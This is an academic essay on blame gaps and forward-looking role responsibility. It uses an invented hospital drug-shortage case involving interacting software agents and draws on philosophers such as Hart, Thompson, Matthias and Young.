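# Assigned duties in place of blame: forward-looking and role responsibility as a remedy for blame gaps

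## Blame gaps and the different meanings of "responsible"

When serious harm occurs, people usually look for someone to blame. This works well enough when one person did one bad thing. But when the harm comes from the combined work of many people and of software that orders, schedules and decides on their behalf, the result can be a *blame gap*, in which nobody behaved badly enough to fairly receive as much blame as the harm seems to call for. One proposal is to give named posts duties of care, monitoring and repair in advance, instead of looking for a culprit afterwards. Whether such duties can replace blame depends a good deal on what "responsible" means, and the word has several meanings.

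### The hospital case

In an invented example, a hospital uses a software agent to order its drugs. The agent forecasts each ward's needs from recent use and keeps updating its forecasts. It orders late to avoid waste, since the supplier has delivered overnight for two years. The supplier has its own stock agent, which shares out boxes when a product runs short and fills open orders first. One Thursday a drug runs short. The hospital has no open order for it, so the stock agent sends the last boxes elsewhere. That evening a third agent, which assigns the hospital's patients to beds, moves two patients who need the drug to a ward that seldom uses it. On Friday the ordering agent detects the rise in use and places an order, but the supplier has nothing left. By Saturday night the shelf is empty, and a patient who needs a dose at once does not get it and suffers lasting harm.

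Each agent worked within its specification, and the four people involved acted reasonably. The purchasing manager had approved the late ordering, which had saved money without a single shortage. The ward manager had checked the shelf on Friday morning and found more than the required minimum. An engineer at the firm that sold the ordering agent had tested it against the hospital's records. The chief information officer had allowed the agents to exchange orders after a safety review that met every standard then in force.

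### Four senses and two directions

The question of who was responsible for what happened to the patient can have four meanings, which the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished and illustrated with a drunken captain who loses his ship. *Role-responsibility* covers the duties that come with a post, so the captain has to look after his passengers and the ward manager has to keep count of the drugs. *Causal responsibility* means merely contributing to an outcome, and things can have it as well as people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a faulty gasket that makes a car break down, and the late-ordering rule contributed to the empty shelf in much the same way. *Capacity-responsibility* is the ordinary adult ability to understand and control what one is doing. A person has *liability-responsibility* if they may properly be blamed, punished or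 made to pay for the outcome.

A person can easily be responsible in some of these senses but not others. All four people in the hospital case have the capacity and a role, and each had some causal part in the events, but it does not follow that any of them is liable.

Hart's list does not sort the senses by time, and for the question of duties and blame the direction in time matters most. The philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel has given a short formula for each direction:

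- *Forward-looking responsibility*: A owes it to B to see to it that X.
- *Backward-looking responsibility*: it is fitting for B to hold A responsible for X.

A and B are persons or bodies of persons, and X may be a task, an action, an outcome or a field of authority. Both formulas include B, and A's duties to different Bs can conflict. For example, the purchasing manager may owe the finance director a small stock and the patients an ample one. "See to it" is broader than "do", since a ward manager who owes her patients a stocked shelf can send a nurse to count the stock. Role responsibility is the part of forward-looking responsibility that comes with a post. A passer-by who ought to pull a child out of a pond has forward-looking responsibility without holding a post.

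Backward-looking responsibility covers three things that people run together in ordinary talk. *Accountability*, or answerability, is being open to a fair demand for an explanation. *Blameworthiness* is deserving censure or resentment because one has no good explanation. *Liability* is having to pay, compensate or accept a penalty. The patient's family can fairly ask the chief information officer why he let the agents of two organisations deal with each other unsupervised. If he has a good answer, he was accountable but not blameworthy. The hospital may still have to pay, because the law sometimes makes an organisation liable for harm it caused without doing anything wrong.

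### When blame is fair

Philosophers disagree on the exact conditions for fair blame, but five recur. The candidate must be a moral agent, have helped cause the harm, have done something wrong, have known or been in a position to know the relevant facts, and have acted freely. The last two go back to Aristotle, who treated ignorance and compulsion as excuses. In the hospital case, every candidate fails at least one condition.

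| Candidate | What fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The three software agents | Moral agency | They contributed to the shortage, but blame cannot reach them |
| Purchasing manager | Wrongdoing | Late ordering was a sound policy, given the supplier's record |
| Ward manager | Knowledge and freedom | The shelf held more than the minimum on Friday, and she had no say in the transfers |
| Vendor engineer | Knowledge | Nothing in the records showed a shortage and a transfer falling together |
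| Chief information officer | Wrongdoing | He knew that linked agents can go wrong, and took the precautions that a careful person in his post would take |

The verdict on the software rests on an argument in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on AI. Calling someone morally responsible means treating them as a proper target for praise, anger or punishment, and it is pointless to direct these at something they cannot affect. The argument applies to present machines and does not rule out that later ones could be morally responsible.

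Almost everyone in the table meets the causal contribution condition. There would have been a dose on the shelf if the purchasing manager had insisted on a larger reserve, or if the chief information officer had kept the agents apart. People escape blame because they fail the other conditions, though this verdict is least certain for the engineer.

### Many hands

The older source of blame gaps, which doesn't involve machines, is what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual responses relied on hierarchical or collective responsibility, but Thompson thought both distorted the notion of moral responsibility. He preferred to judge people by what they caused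 and whether they could have done otherwise.

This approach holds more people responsible than one might expect. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, examined the excuses people in large organisations offer and found many of them inadequate. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuses one person, it can excuse the next, and so on until nobody is responsible. The remedy is to loosen the ordinary causal test, under which an act is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Under the looser test, an act also counts if it *would* have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present.

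Thompson treats ignorance similarly. On Thompson's view, an executive need not have foreseen a subordinate's particular blunder; it is enough that the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen a shortage and a transfer on the same Thursday, but any competent engineer knows that stock can run out. So the vendor engineer cannot plead ignorance, but still has an excuse if the testing for shortages was as thorough as the job required. That excuse rests on the wrongdoing condition rather than the knowledge condition.

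Thompson argues that even after we have found everyone who made a mistake and given each a due share of blame, the enormity of an oil spill or a financial crisis exceeds the sum of the individual faults. His examples involve plenty of real fault, while the hospital case is the extreme in which no one is at fault.

Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, includes this remainder in the definition of a gap, which is a mismatch between how much responsibility we can attribute under leading theories and how much we should attribute according to robust intuitions. A gap can therefore exist even when several people are partly to blame. One of his illustrations, taken from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is the ferry that sank in the English Channel on 6 March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously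 enough at fault for a penalty that seemed fitting.

The problem of many hands can arise with only a few people. In another of Da Silva's cases, a three-member committee at an employee-owned firm decides whether to cut pay to fund safety measures. The cut goes through only if each of three issues wins a majority. Suppose that each member votes against a different issue. Every issue then passes by two votes to one and the cut goes through, although every member opposed it by rejecting one of the necessary points. An employee who feels wronged has no member to complain to whose votes supported the cut. The hospital case has a somewhat similar structure, since each agent settled its own question correctly and nobody decided whether the ward should run out.

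### Learning machines

The other source is newer. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with how makers and users of ordinary machines divide responsibility. The manual states how a device will behave. An operator who follows the manual can predict what the device will do and accepts responsibility for the results. If the device departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias applies this even to candles. Someone who burns the house down with a candle that burned normally has only himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

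Machines that learn in use upset the arrangement because they change their own rules after they leave the factory. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the thirty-fourth floor, and he misses a meeting, which causes a large loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted that wait, because the system had altered its own parameters, even if someone can prove that its average waiting times will approach the optimum. The wait is not an ordinary defect either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors to learn. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them, and that society must either do without such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

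The conclusion depends on what the manufacturer must be able to foresee. No manufacturer could foresee that wait on that floor, but any of them could foresee that a lift which learns by trial and error will sometimes strand somebody. By Thompson's standard for executives, that would defeat a plea of ignorance. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, allowing that the maker might answer for selling lifts of this type without proper warning. But the fault would then be the missing warning, and if the maker gave one and no better system was on the market, it is hard to see what the maker did wrong.

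In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the responsibility gap attributed to new AI systems reduces to the problems of many hands and collective agency. The hospital case fits that view fairly well, because the shelf could have been just as empty if the ordering agent had followed a fixed timetable and learned nothing. The lift case fits less well, because the lift had one maker and one operator.

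### Four gaps or one

Gaps can arise in kinds of responsibility other than blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes at least four gaps, with different causes.

The *culpability gap* is another name for the blame gap, in which people contribute to a harm but have legitimate excuses. The *moral accountability gap* arises when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another, as when a doctor relies on a diagnostic system that neither she nor its designers understand. The ward manager would face this gap if the family asked her why two more patients had arrived on Thursday and she could only reply that the bed system had sent them.

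The *public accountability gap* concerns officials, who owe explanations to a forum that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Officials who once dealt with citizens face to face have lost much of their discretion to programmers and data analysts, often in private firms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors who could not or would not explain their systems' mistakes with welfare benefits in some American states. An inquiry into the hospital's shortage would face the same problem if the supplier treated its allocation rules as a trade secret.

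Unlike these three backward-looking gaps, the *active responsibility gap* is forward-looking. It exists when people fail to see their obligations regarding the systems they build and use, or are unable or unwilling to meet them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a technology manager who sincerely believes that her products do good and that their side effects on privacy or political freedom are not her concern. They also describe soldiers who know the law of war but cannot keep to it because they have had too little training with a new weapon or too little practice in resisting pressure from above. In the hospital case, nobody thought it was their job to watch how the three agents behaved together.

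The *substitution claim* is that forward-looking duties assigned to roles can replace blame where blame cannot be allocated. This amounts to addressing the culpability gap by closing the active responsibility gap. Da Silva gives a reason for caution when he objects to putting the four gaps under one heading, because a remedy for one may leave another untouched. For example, requiring AI systems to be explainable might improve public accountability and still leave victims with nobody to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply in effect that the gaps are interconnected, so work on one often requires work on the others. Both points can be true. The shortage might never have happened if someone had been watching the agents, but appointing someone now would not give this patient anyone to blame.

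### Those who deny the gap

Several philosophers think the whole worry is mistaken or much exaggerated. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives a good argument for this view, which challenges the assumption that responsibility requires control. Suppose a driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. We hold him responsible even though he had no control at that moment, because he knew he might have a seizure, weighed the risk and chose to drive. The commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the owner who sends out a self-driving car are in the same position. They cannot predict which accident will happen, but the kinds of accident are foreseeable, and a user who has not thought about them should have. By this reasoning, people who knowingly take a risk are responsible for the resulting harm, so the purchasing manager and the chief information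 officer are responsible for the empty shelf, since both knew that software and suppliers sometimes fail.

The example persuades because the driver seems to have taken a risk he should not have taken. Suppose instead that he has had no seizure for ten years and his doctor has cleared him to drive. He still knows that a seizure is possible and still chooses to drive, but few people would blame him for the injury. Every healthy driver also knowingly accepts some risk of hitting a cyclist. Whether a driver is guilty or merely unlucky depends on whether the risk was acceptable. The chapter leaves out this wrongdoing condition and treats causal involvement, autonomy and knowledge as sufficient. The two hospital managers are like the driver whose doctor has cleared him. The chapter's claim is limited in any case, since it grants that a gap may exist where the consequences are unforeseeable.

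The same chapter gives a different answer to the problem of many hands, using the 1987 ferry sinking as its example. On this account, several people were morally responsible for the sinking, including the crewman who slept while the doors stood open, and the only difficulty is knowing who was responsible for what, and to what extent. This may well be right about the ferry, where there was fault to trace, but it cannot be right about the hospital case, where we know everything that everyone did and thought, and still no one was at fault.

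Peter Königs (2022) accepts that gaps can arise but denies that they should trouble us much. According to Champagne's reply, *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), Königs argues that if an autonomous system does harm because somebody was negligent, reckless or malicious, that person is plainly blameworthy, and the system's autonomy is not a plausible excuse for anyone. Gaps can therefore arise only where the harm is "not due to carelessness or malice", so they are less common than the alarm suggests, and people still have an incentive to take care.

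Champagne answers that a responsibility gap nobody need worry about makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one, because if it is good to be able to assign responsibility, it is bad to be unable to. This is too quick, since being unable to assign guilt is no loss when no one is guilty. He also argues that a truly autonomous robot cuts the causal link to its makers, so that even careful engineers could not foresee and limit the harm. But he has in mind an autonomy close to free will, which an agent that orders drugs within its specification does not have. A simpler reply to Königs is that the hospital case belongs to the class of cases he sets aside. Whether that class should trouble us depends on what blame does for victims and for the rest of us, and on whether anything else can do it.

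The hardest challenge is the claim that such cases involve no gap at all. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that either the harm is blameless or indirect blame falls on designers, manufacturers or regulators, and that neither case leaves a gap. Simpson and Müller, whose earlier argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss at length, compare these cases to bridge collapses. Bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took all reasonable precautions, and we accept this provided that the risk was as low as technology allowed and nobody bore an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but they doubt that the comparison settles which ones. Engineers know what reasonable care for a bridge is, but it is disputed whether anyone can set a comparable standard for systems whose behaviour emerges from many makers and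 users.

Da Silva takes from Johannes Himmelreich a test of whether the wish for a culprit is more than grief. A gap exists only if a human being who had done what the machine or organisation did would have been responsible. The hospital case seems to pass this test, unlike a flood. Suppose a single clerk placed the hospital's orders, shared out the supplier's stock and assigned the beds. If he sent the last boxes away on Thursday and moved two patients who needed them onto the ward that evening, he would have a great deal to answer for. A denier can object that no such clerk existed and that nobody had all the facts, so the family's wish for a culprit, however natural, has no proper target. That may be right about blame, but it leaves open why nobody had all the facts and whether somebody should have. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp themselves think the real problem lies here, in building machines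 so that the risk they carry is morally acceptable, and somebody has to see to that before the harm occurs.

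## Duties attached to roles: care, monitoring and repair

An organisation can attach duties to posts to try to make sure that somebody deals with such things. The duties of care, monitoring and repair apply at different times.

- *Care* is the duty to act beforehand as a careful person in the post would act, so that the risk of a stated harm stays acceptably low.
- *Monitoring* is the duty to watch whether an arrangement still works and to intervene when it does not.
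- *Repair* is the duty, once something has gone wrong, to put right what one can, tell those affected what happened, and change the system so that it is less likely to happen again.

In the hospital case, the purchasing manager could have a duty of care to work out, before approving late ordering, how long each ward's stock would last if the overnight delivery failed, and to keep a larger reserve of any drug that patients may need immediately. The ward manager could have a duty of monitoring: each evening she would compare the drugs on the shelf with what the patients due on her ward would need, and if they did not match, she would order by hand or hold back a transfer. The chief information officer could have a duty of repair, even though he had taken every reasonable precaution. He would explain to the family why the shelf was empty, submit their compensation claim to the hospital, and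 have the bed agent report transfers to the ordering agent. None of the three had these duties at the time, which is partly why none of them did anything wrong.

### Tasks and outcomes

The ward manager had one duty on Friday morning, to check that the shelf held the required minimum, and she carried it out. The political philosopher Robert Goodin's distinction between tasks and responsibility for outcomes explains why this did not help the patient. A *task* is a definite thing to do, while responsibility for an *outcome* is a responsibility to see to it that some state of affairs comes about, by whatever suitable means.

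Goodin also set out what seeing to it involves, in a passage that van de Poel and Sand (2023) quote in full in *Responsibility beyond Control*. The responsible person must satisfy herself that some process is at work that will bring X about, check from time to time that it is still running as expected, and alter or replace it if it no longer seems likely to succeed. It is not enough that X happens, so if the ward had stayed stocked by luck, the ward manager would not have seen to it.

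Goodin uses the word "duty" only for tasks, but in ordinary usage a duty of care or monitoring can be either a task or a responsibility for an outcome. The ward manager's task might be to count the boxes every morning and ring the purchasing office if there are fewer than twenty. Her responsibility for an outcome would be to see to it that her patients get the drug when they need it. Anyone can check whether she did the count, but she can do it perfectly and still leave a patient without a dose. Responsibility for the outcome covers events that nobody thought to list, such as a transfer on the evening of a shortage. It is also more demanding, and it is harder to tell afterwards whether she fulfilled it.

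The two versions differ in what a critic has to show. Suppose she had skipped the morning count. The family could fairly hold her to account for the harm only if the missed count contributed to the empty shelf. But if she owed it to her patients to keep the shelf stocked and had supervised nothing, the empty shelf would be reason enough to demand an explanation.

Someone can fulfil a responsibility for an outcome even if the outcome does not occur. Van de Poel and Sand give the example of the director of a public transport company, who is responsible for passengers' safety. We expect the director to see to it that the company hires qualified drivers, buys safe vehicles and inspects them regularly. If a storm or a terrorist attack then injures passengers, the director may still have done everything the responsibility required. Van de Poel and Sand derive from this two conditions for giving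 someone a forward-looking responsibility. The person must know at least one feasible process that leads to the outcome, and must be able to monitor that process and intervene in it to ensure the outcome under normal circumstances.

How much anyone can ask of the ward manager depends on what counts as "normal". Shortages and transfers are each normal in a hospital, but it is harder to say whether a shortage and a transfer on the same Thursday still are. The condition about intervening is clearer. The ward manager had no say in the transfers, so the hospital cannot fairly make her responsible for the supply unless it also gives her advance notice of transfers and the power to hold one back.

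### Handing supervision on

The activities on Goodin's list are all forms of supervision. The ward manager can delegate some of this supervision as well as the counting itself, perhaps to a deputy who checks the nurses' counts or to a program that raises an alarm when stock runs low. But she still has to know that the deputy is checking or that the alarm works, and to act if not. If she asks a third person to watch the deputy, she has to supervise that person. Each step may leave her with less to do, but she has to keep some of the supervision herself, because someone who has stopped checking altogether is no longer seeing to it that the shelf stays stocked.

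There is less room to delegate when supervising is itself the task. In the engineering ethics case *Question of Delegating Responsibilities*, an engineer called Dan Dorset is about to lose a ski trip because equipment whose installation he must supervise has arrived late. A colleague is qualified to take over, but Joseph Ellin, in his commentary on the case, thinks that Dorset must stay, and suggests that he ask his company to refund the payment he has lost. Ellin is right if Dorset's duty is to supervise in person. But if his duty is to ensure a sound installation, he could get his employer's agreement, brief the colleague and phone from the slopes to check on the work.

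### Who should hold the duties

Much of the philosophical work on allocating duties concerns bad situations that already exist, and it usually starts from the political philosopher David Miller. In *Distributing responsibilities*, Miller (2001) defines remedial responsibility for a bad situation as a special obligation to put it right, one that other people do not share equally. Iwaki (2024), in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, contrasts this approach with reparation. Reparatory reasoning begins with those who contributed to a loss or gained from it, and requires them to compensate for it in proportion. Miller begins with a situation too serious to leave as it is and looks for someone to deal with it, even someone who had no part in causing it. In a thesis on Miller's later work, Dzah lists connections that can pick a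 person out, including causal responsibility, moral responsibility, benefit, capacity and community. Moral responsibility picks out no one in the hospital case, because no one was to blame.

Causing harm is a natural ground for a duty of repair. Van de Poel and Sand imagine someone who, because of a condition he cannot control, suddenly slaps the person he is talking to and hurts them badly. Blame would be inappropriate, but once he has regained control he ought to help and call a doctor. The harm in this example has one obvious cause, whereas in the hospital case all four people, the software and the supplier contributed to the shortage, and there is no sensible way to say how much each contributed. Iwaki calls this the disentanglement problem and thinks it is nearly impossible to solve for large economic systems. Van de Poel and Sand also doubt that a causal connection without blame or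 liability is enough to oblige someone to take on a new responsibility, though it can add weight to other reasons.

A second ground is benefit. *The Food Warden* (Robaey, Spruit and van de Poel, 2017) discusses a proposal that because the owners of a new technology profit from it, they should learn about its possible hazards so that they can act if one appears. Late ordering saved the hospital money, which is a good reason for it to pay for some of the monitoring and repair. But the purchasing manager presumably drew the same salary either way, so benefit is a poor guide to which employees should do the work.

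Capacity seems more promising. The strongest swimmer on the beach is the obvious person to save a drowning child. In a passage quoted in Ballivian's blog post *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), Miller pointed out that this principle mixes how effective a rescuer would be with how great a burden the rescue would place on that rescuer. The strongest swimmer may be terrified of the water. Ballivian replies that this burden has nothing to do with capacity. He thinks two people who can save the child equally well have equally strong obligations to help, even if one of them would ruin her work clothes.

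This is plausible for a once-in-a-lifetime emergency. But a duty attached to a role may have to be performed every night, and then the burden matters a great deal, whether or not we call it part of capacity. The vendor's engineer may understand the ordering agent best, but having her watch one ward's shelf every evening would be an absurd use of her time. Capacity can also change. The hospital can give the ward manager access to the transfer list, so that she can do what only the bed agent's operators could do before.

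Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and distributing responsibilities*, objects that Miller's theory can leave states with no duty to remedy deprivation that they caused elsewhere and are morally responsible for. The objection has less force where nobody did wrong. But if the chief information officer had been careless, giving the whole repair to whoever could do it best would leave him with no duty to contribute. A hospital can avoid this by having the most capable person act first and settling afterwards who bears the cost.

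A special relationship to the people at risk can also be grounds for assigning someone a duty. The patients are in the ward manager's care and rely on her in a way that they do not rely on an engineer they have never met. That is a reason to have her monitor their supply, provided that she has the means.

The remaining ground is consent. Van de Poel and Sand argue that when others give a person a responsibility for something beyond his control, it becomes a moral responsibility only if he accepts it, or at least accepts the task that goes with it. Their example is a politician or diplomat whose government charges him with solving the conflict in the Middle East. Until he accepts, he has at most a political or legal task. Consent answers a complaint of unfairness better than any other ground, since the holder of a post can usually refuse it. But people accept jobs without knowing every duty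 they will involve. The purchasing manager may have taken his before the hospital bought any software agents, and it is doubtful that he agreed to supervise one by taking the job. A person can also consent to a task he is unable to do, as the diplomat might.

The grounds that matter most for assigning a duty depend on the duty. Before a harm there is no causal contribution to trace, so care and monitoring must rest mainly on capacity, relation and consent, with benefit helping to decide who pays. Causal contribution becomes important for repair. Sharing the duties equally, an idea familiar from debates on climate change, would be fair in one sense, but four people with very unequal access to the agents' records could not carry out their shares equally well.

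### Whether a post creates a moral duty

If the hospital writes "monitors the supply of critical drugs" into the ward manager's job description, she has an institutional duty, and her employer can discipline her for neglecting it. Whether she also has a moral duty is a separate question. In *Role Obligations* (1994), Michael Hardimon argues that role obligations are central to morality. He defines a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role, has its content fixed by the role's function, and has a "normative force" that "flows from the role". In *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (1996), Simmons defends a version of the view that Hardimon attacks. On that view, an institution's assignment of a duty has no moral weight in itself, and any moral force has to come from outside the role, for example from a promise.

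For most hospital posts the two views give the same result. The ward manager agreed to do the job, patients rely on her to do it, and a drug shortage can injure them, so she has plenty of moral reasons to do it apart from the role itself. The views differ when the hospital adds a duty by memorandum and she never agrees to it. Hardimon could say that the duty binds her if it belongs to the function of running a ward. Simmons would want to know what she had agreed to, or what else made it wrong for her to ignore the memorandum. *All Together Now* takes a position between these. It argues that merely occupying a socially recognised role creates moral duties, though defeasible ones, because there is a moral need for a system of social institutions. This seems about right for the hospital. Patients are safer if staff can count on each other to do what their posts require without first checking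 who promised what, but a badly designed duty can still be outweighed by something more important.

Philosophers also disagree about how a role changes what its holder ought to do. Hamish Russell compares three models. On the *balancing* model, a role adds reasons that its holder weighs against all the others. On the *shielding* model, a role has its own moral code, which blocks every outside reason. Russell prefers a *filtering* model, on which a role selectively narrows the range of considerations on which its holder may or must act. Shielding would let a hospital purchasing manager whose job is to keep stocks low ignore the patients, which cannot be right. Balancing would require him to weigh the whole hospital's interests every time he approved an order. Filtering would let him ignore most matters, such as which supplier most needs the business, but a sound filter could not exclude patient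 safety.

Some jobs screen people by the wrong standard. Collins, in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, describes a financial adviser who can pass probation only by putting clients into high-risk investments. The chapter's title suggests one response, which is to look within the role for an obligation to change what the role demands. Likewise, a hospital purchasing manager judged only on savings might have a duty to the hospital to tell his superiors that this is the wrong measure.

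### Gaps before the harm

Assigning duties does not eliminate gaps, because forward-looking responsibility has them too. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* reports that the problem of many hands also has a forward-looking variety, in which many people have to act together to achieve something. Van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues (2011), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, define the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility that may be morally problematic, depending on why we distribute responsibility. A gap in blame may be harmless if nobody deserves blame, since we distribute blame largely to treat people as they deserve. But monitoring duties are meant to prevent harm, so a gap in them is bad whenever it allows a preventable harm, even if everyone is innocent.

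Giving a duty to everyone can produce such a gap. *Research funders' roles and perceived responsibilities*, a study of Swedish funders of clinical research, notes that when everyone involved is collectively responsible for putting results into practice, it may become no one's responsibility. A rule that all staff in the hospital must watch for shortages would probably have the same effect.

A gap also arises when nobody has enough control, as in the shortage, which arose between two organisations. The ward manager can watch her own shelf, but no one at the hospital can inspect or stop the supplier's stock agent, and no one at the supplier knows which beds are filling up. Under the two conditions above, no single person could fairly be responsible for how the three agents behave together.

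Van de Poel and Sand think that a person can still *take* such a responsibility if she reasonably believes she can acquire the control it needs. They imagine someone who is worried about traffic in her neighbourhood but cannot lower a speed limit or install traffic lights. It would be unreasonable to hold her responsible for the safety of the streets, but she can take on that responsibility and then organise the neighbours or stand for the city council. Taking it on is usually more than morality demands, but it may become obligatory if the problem is serious and urgent, if she has or can acquire a rare ability to deal with it, or if she is already connected to it, for instance because it falls within her authority. The chief information officer fits that description fairly well. He linked the agents, and he is well placed to ask the supplier for a shared record of shortages and a way to suspend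 automatic orders.

Makers and users of machines that learn in use can have prospective duties even if they cannot foresee what such a system will do or correct its course after release. Perhaps they cannot have a duty to see to the outcome, but they still decide whether to release the system, where, and with what means of stopping it. They can therefore have a duty to assess the risks and what the system will mean for the people who live with it. Unpredictability does mean that some duties must be met earlier. A maker who can neither predict a system nor recall it has to meet most of them before release, and may have to conclude that the system should stay in the laboratory.

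### The Food Warden workshop

Robaey and colleagues studied how people allocate duties in practice and whether they then allocate blame the same way. On 30 September 2015 they brought together eleven people from government, research and industry to discuss the Food Warden, a sensor designed by a student team at the University of Groningen. The device consists of harmless soil bacteria in a sealed pocket inside a meat package, and it would replace the expiry date by detecting when the meat goes off. The participants had to imagine that it was already on the market.

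They first settled on eleven possible problems, including an unreliable sensor, bacteria that survive outside the packaging, a child who swallows the sensor, fraud, and unclear instructions. They then voted three times, mostly through anonymous software, on which phase of the product's life to assign each problem to. The phases were research and development, market approval, use in industry, the retailer, the consumer and waste disposal. In the last vote, each participant could assign a problem to only one phase. All or a clear majority assigned five of the eleven problems to research and development, and some participants put another four there. No other phase received as many. The group split over unclear instructions, with about half choosing market approval, about a quarter industry, and the rest the retailer or the developers. With a real product, such a split could easily leave a gap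 in responsibility, since each party might expect another to write the manual properly.

The organisers next described a children's party at which every child fell ill after eating hamburgers from a snack bar. Some of the sensor pockets had torn open, but nobody knew when. Most participants blamed the snack bar, a retailer, although they had given retailers few of the duties. Nine of the eleven thought the developers should have foreseen such an event, yet the developers received much less blame. Robaey and colleagues had expected blame to follow duties at least roughly, but they found no relation between the two. They suggest that people look to root causes when they want to prevent harm, and to the nearest cause once a particular harm has occurred.

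The group was tiny, only one participant worked in research and development, and none represented consumers, so the organisers rightly do not generalise from the result. The mismatch does not show that the participants were confused, since a developer can fulfil many duties while a snack bar breaks its only one, and the story did not say who had failed at what. Their reasons are more revealing, because some said that the retailer was to blame until someone could prove a mistake elsewhere in the chain. They had just spent about an hour assigning duties for every phase of the product, yet they named a culprit before anyone had established a breach of duty.

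## The argument for assigning duties in place of blame

The substitution claim is that when nobody deserves blame for a harm, people should assign duties instead of looking for a culprit. The argument for it has three premises.

1. In some cases nobody is blameworthy to the degree that the harm seems to call for.
2. We can assign duties to prevent and repair such harm to people who were not at fault.
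3. Such duties secure what we wanted from blame.
4. So in these cases we should assign duties instead.

The conclusion calls for different duties depending on whether a harm has already happened or similar harms may follow. A new duty to monitor the ward's stock comes too late for the patient who went without a dose on Saturday night, and only a remedial duty can help. Duties of care and monitoring protect later patients. A hospital that appoints a monitor but does nothing for the family has acted on only part of the conclusion.

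The hospital case supports premise 1, since every candidate for blame has an excuse or did nothing wrong. Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, deny that technology creates blame gaps. In one of their examples, a spam filter catches the email with a child's positive HIV test, the parent never sees it, and the child dies untreated. The filter is a neural network, which starts from random settings and learns from random batches of data. Søgaard and Stamatiou infer that nobody can separate the errors its developers could foresee from those they could not, so the developers are responsible either for all of them or for none. But they think human conduct raises the same difficulty, because our own decisions are at least as opaque. They conclude that the network adds no new gap.

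However, premise 1 does not include the claim that machines cause the gap. If nobody could tell which consequences of anyone's conduct were foreseeable, there would be more blame gaps than we had supposed. The all-or-nothing choice also depends on a demanding definition, under which an event is foreseeable only if most people would think it highly probable. As with Matthias's lift, a developer can foresee the kind of error without foreseeing the particular instance, and that is enough to justify a duty to take precautions. Søgaard and Stamatiou themselves observe that a developer can meet every accepted standard and still release a network that does harm, which is all that premise 1 requires.

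### Liability and social connection

The best-known argument for responsibility without blame comes from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, whose *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) discusses clothing made in sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which passed its specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who divided the work among small factories and people sewing at home. If activists accuse the owner of one of these factories, he may reply that he is close to insolvency and that competitors would undercut him if he paid more. The shoppers who buy the clothes have never met the workers.

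Young denies that these replies leave nobody responsible. She calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the *liability model*, which picks out particular agents whose voluntary and informed actions caused a harm. Alongside it, she proposes a *social connection model*, in which everyone whose actions contribute to a process that produces injustice is responsible for helping to change that process. The two models differ in five ways.

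| | Liability model | Social connection model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Particular agents, and by implication nobody else | Everyone who contributes, including people who followed the rules |
| Background conditions | Normal and acceptable, so that a wrong is a departure from them | Possibly part of the wrong |
| Direction in time | Mainly backward, to a finished event | Mainly forward, to a process that will go on doing harm |
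| Division | Each agent answers for what he or she caused | All share it, since nobody can trace the separate parts |
| How people meet it | By accepting punishment or paying compensation | Only by joining with others to change the process |

Her reasons are partly practical. Punishing one factory owner leaves the pressures he was under in place, and for each factory that closes, two more are likely to open somewhere else. She also thinks people who are blamed become defensive and look for someone else to accuse, which makes it harder to get them to act together. Others dispute this psychological claim. Smyth (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*, argues that the model is less realistic and less effective than its supporters suppose. Barry and Ferracioli, in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, point out that blaming large companies such as Nike seems to have helped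 mobilise ordinary shoppers.

Young calls the liability model, which assigns blame, indispensable and says that she does not aim "to replace or reject" it. Factory owners who break labour law deserve punishment, and governments that fail to enforce the law deserve blame. The social connection model applies to the remaining cases, in which people have contributed to an injustice without doing anything blameworthy.

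Young's point about background conditions applies to the hospital case, although the case is not an injustice in her sense, which requires that large categories of people face a systematic threat of domination or deprivation. Ordering late and letting the agents exchange orders were both normal and sensible. Normal practice produced the shortage, so anyone looking for a person who departed from it will find nobody.

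Her model fits less well with the idea of a named duty holder, because the responsibility she describes belongs to everyone who takes part. It is therefore likely to be neglected, like a rule that all staff must watch for shortages. In 2005 she left open how to divide this responsibility, but in her later book she suggested four criteria: power over the process, privilege gained from it, interest in changing it, and the ability to organise with others. In the hospital case, the chief information officer and the supplier would be responsible because of their power, the hospital itself because it saved money, and the patients because of their interest in change. Young accepts that victims share responsibility, since sweatshop workers know their conditions best and have the most to gain from organising. A patients' group might likewise press for larger reserves, but it would be odd to tell the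 injured patient that he or she shared the duty to prevent the shortage.

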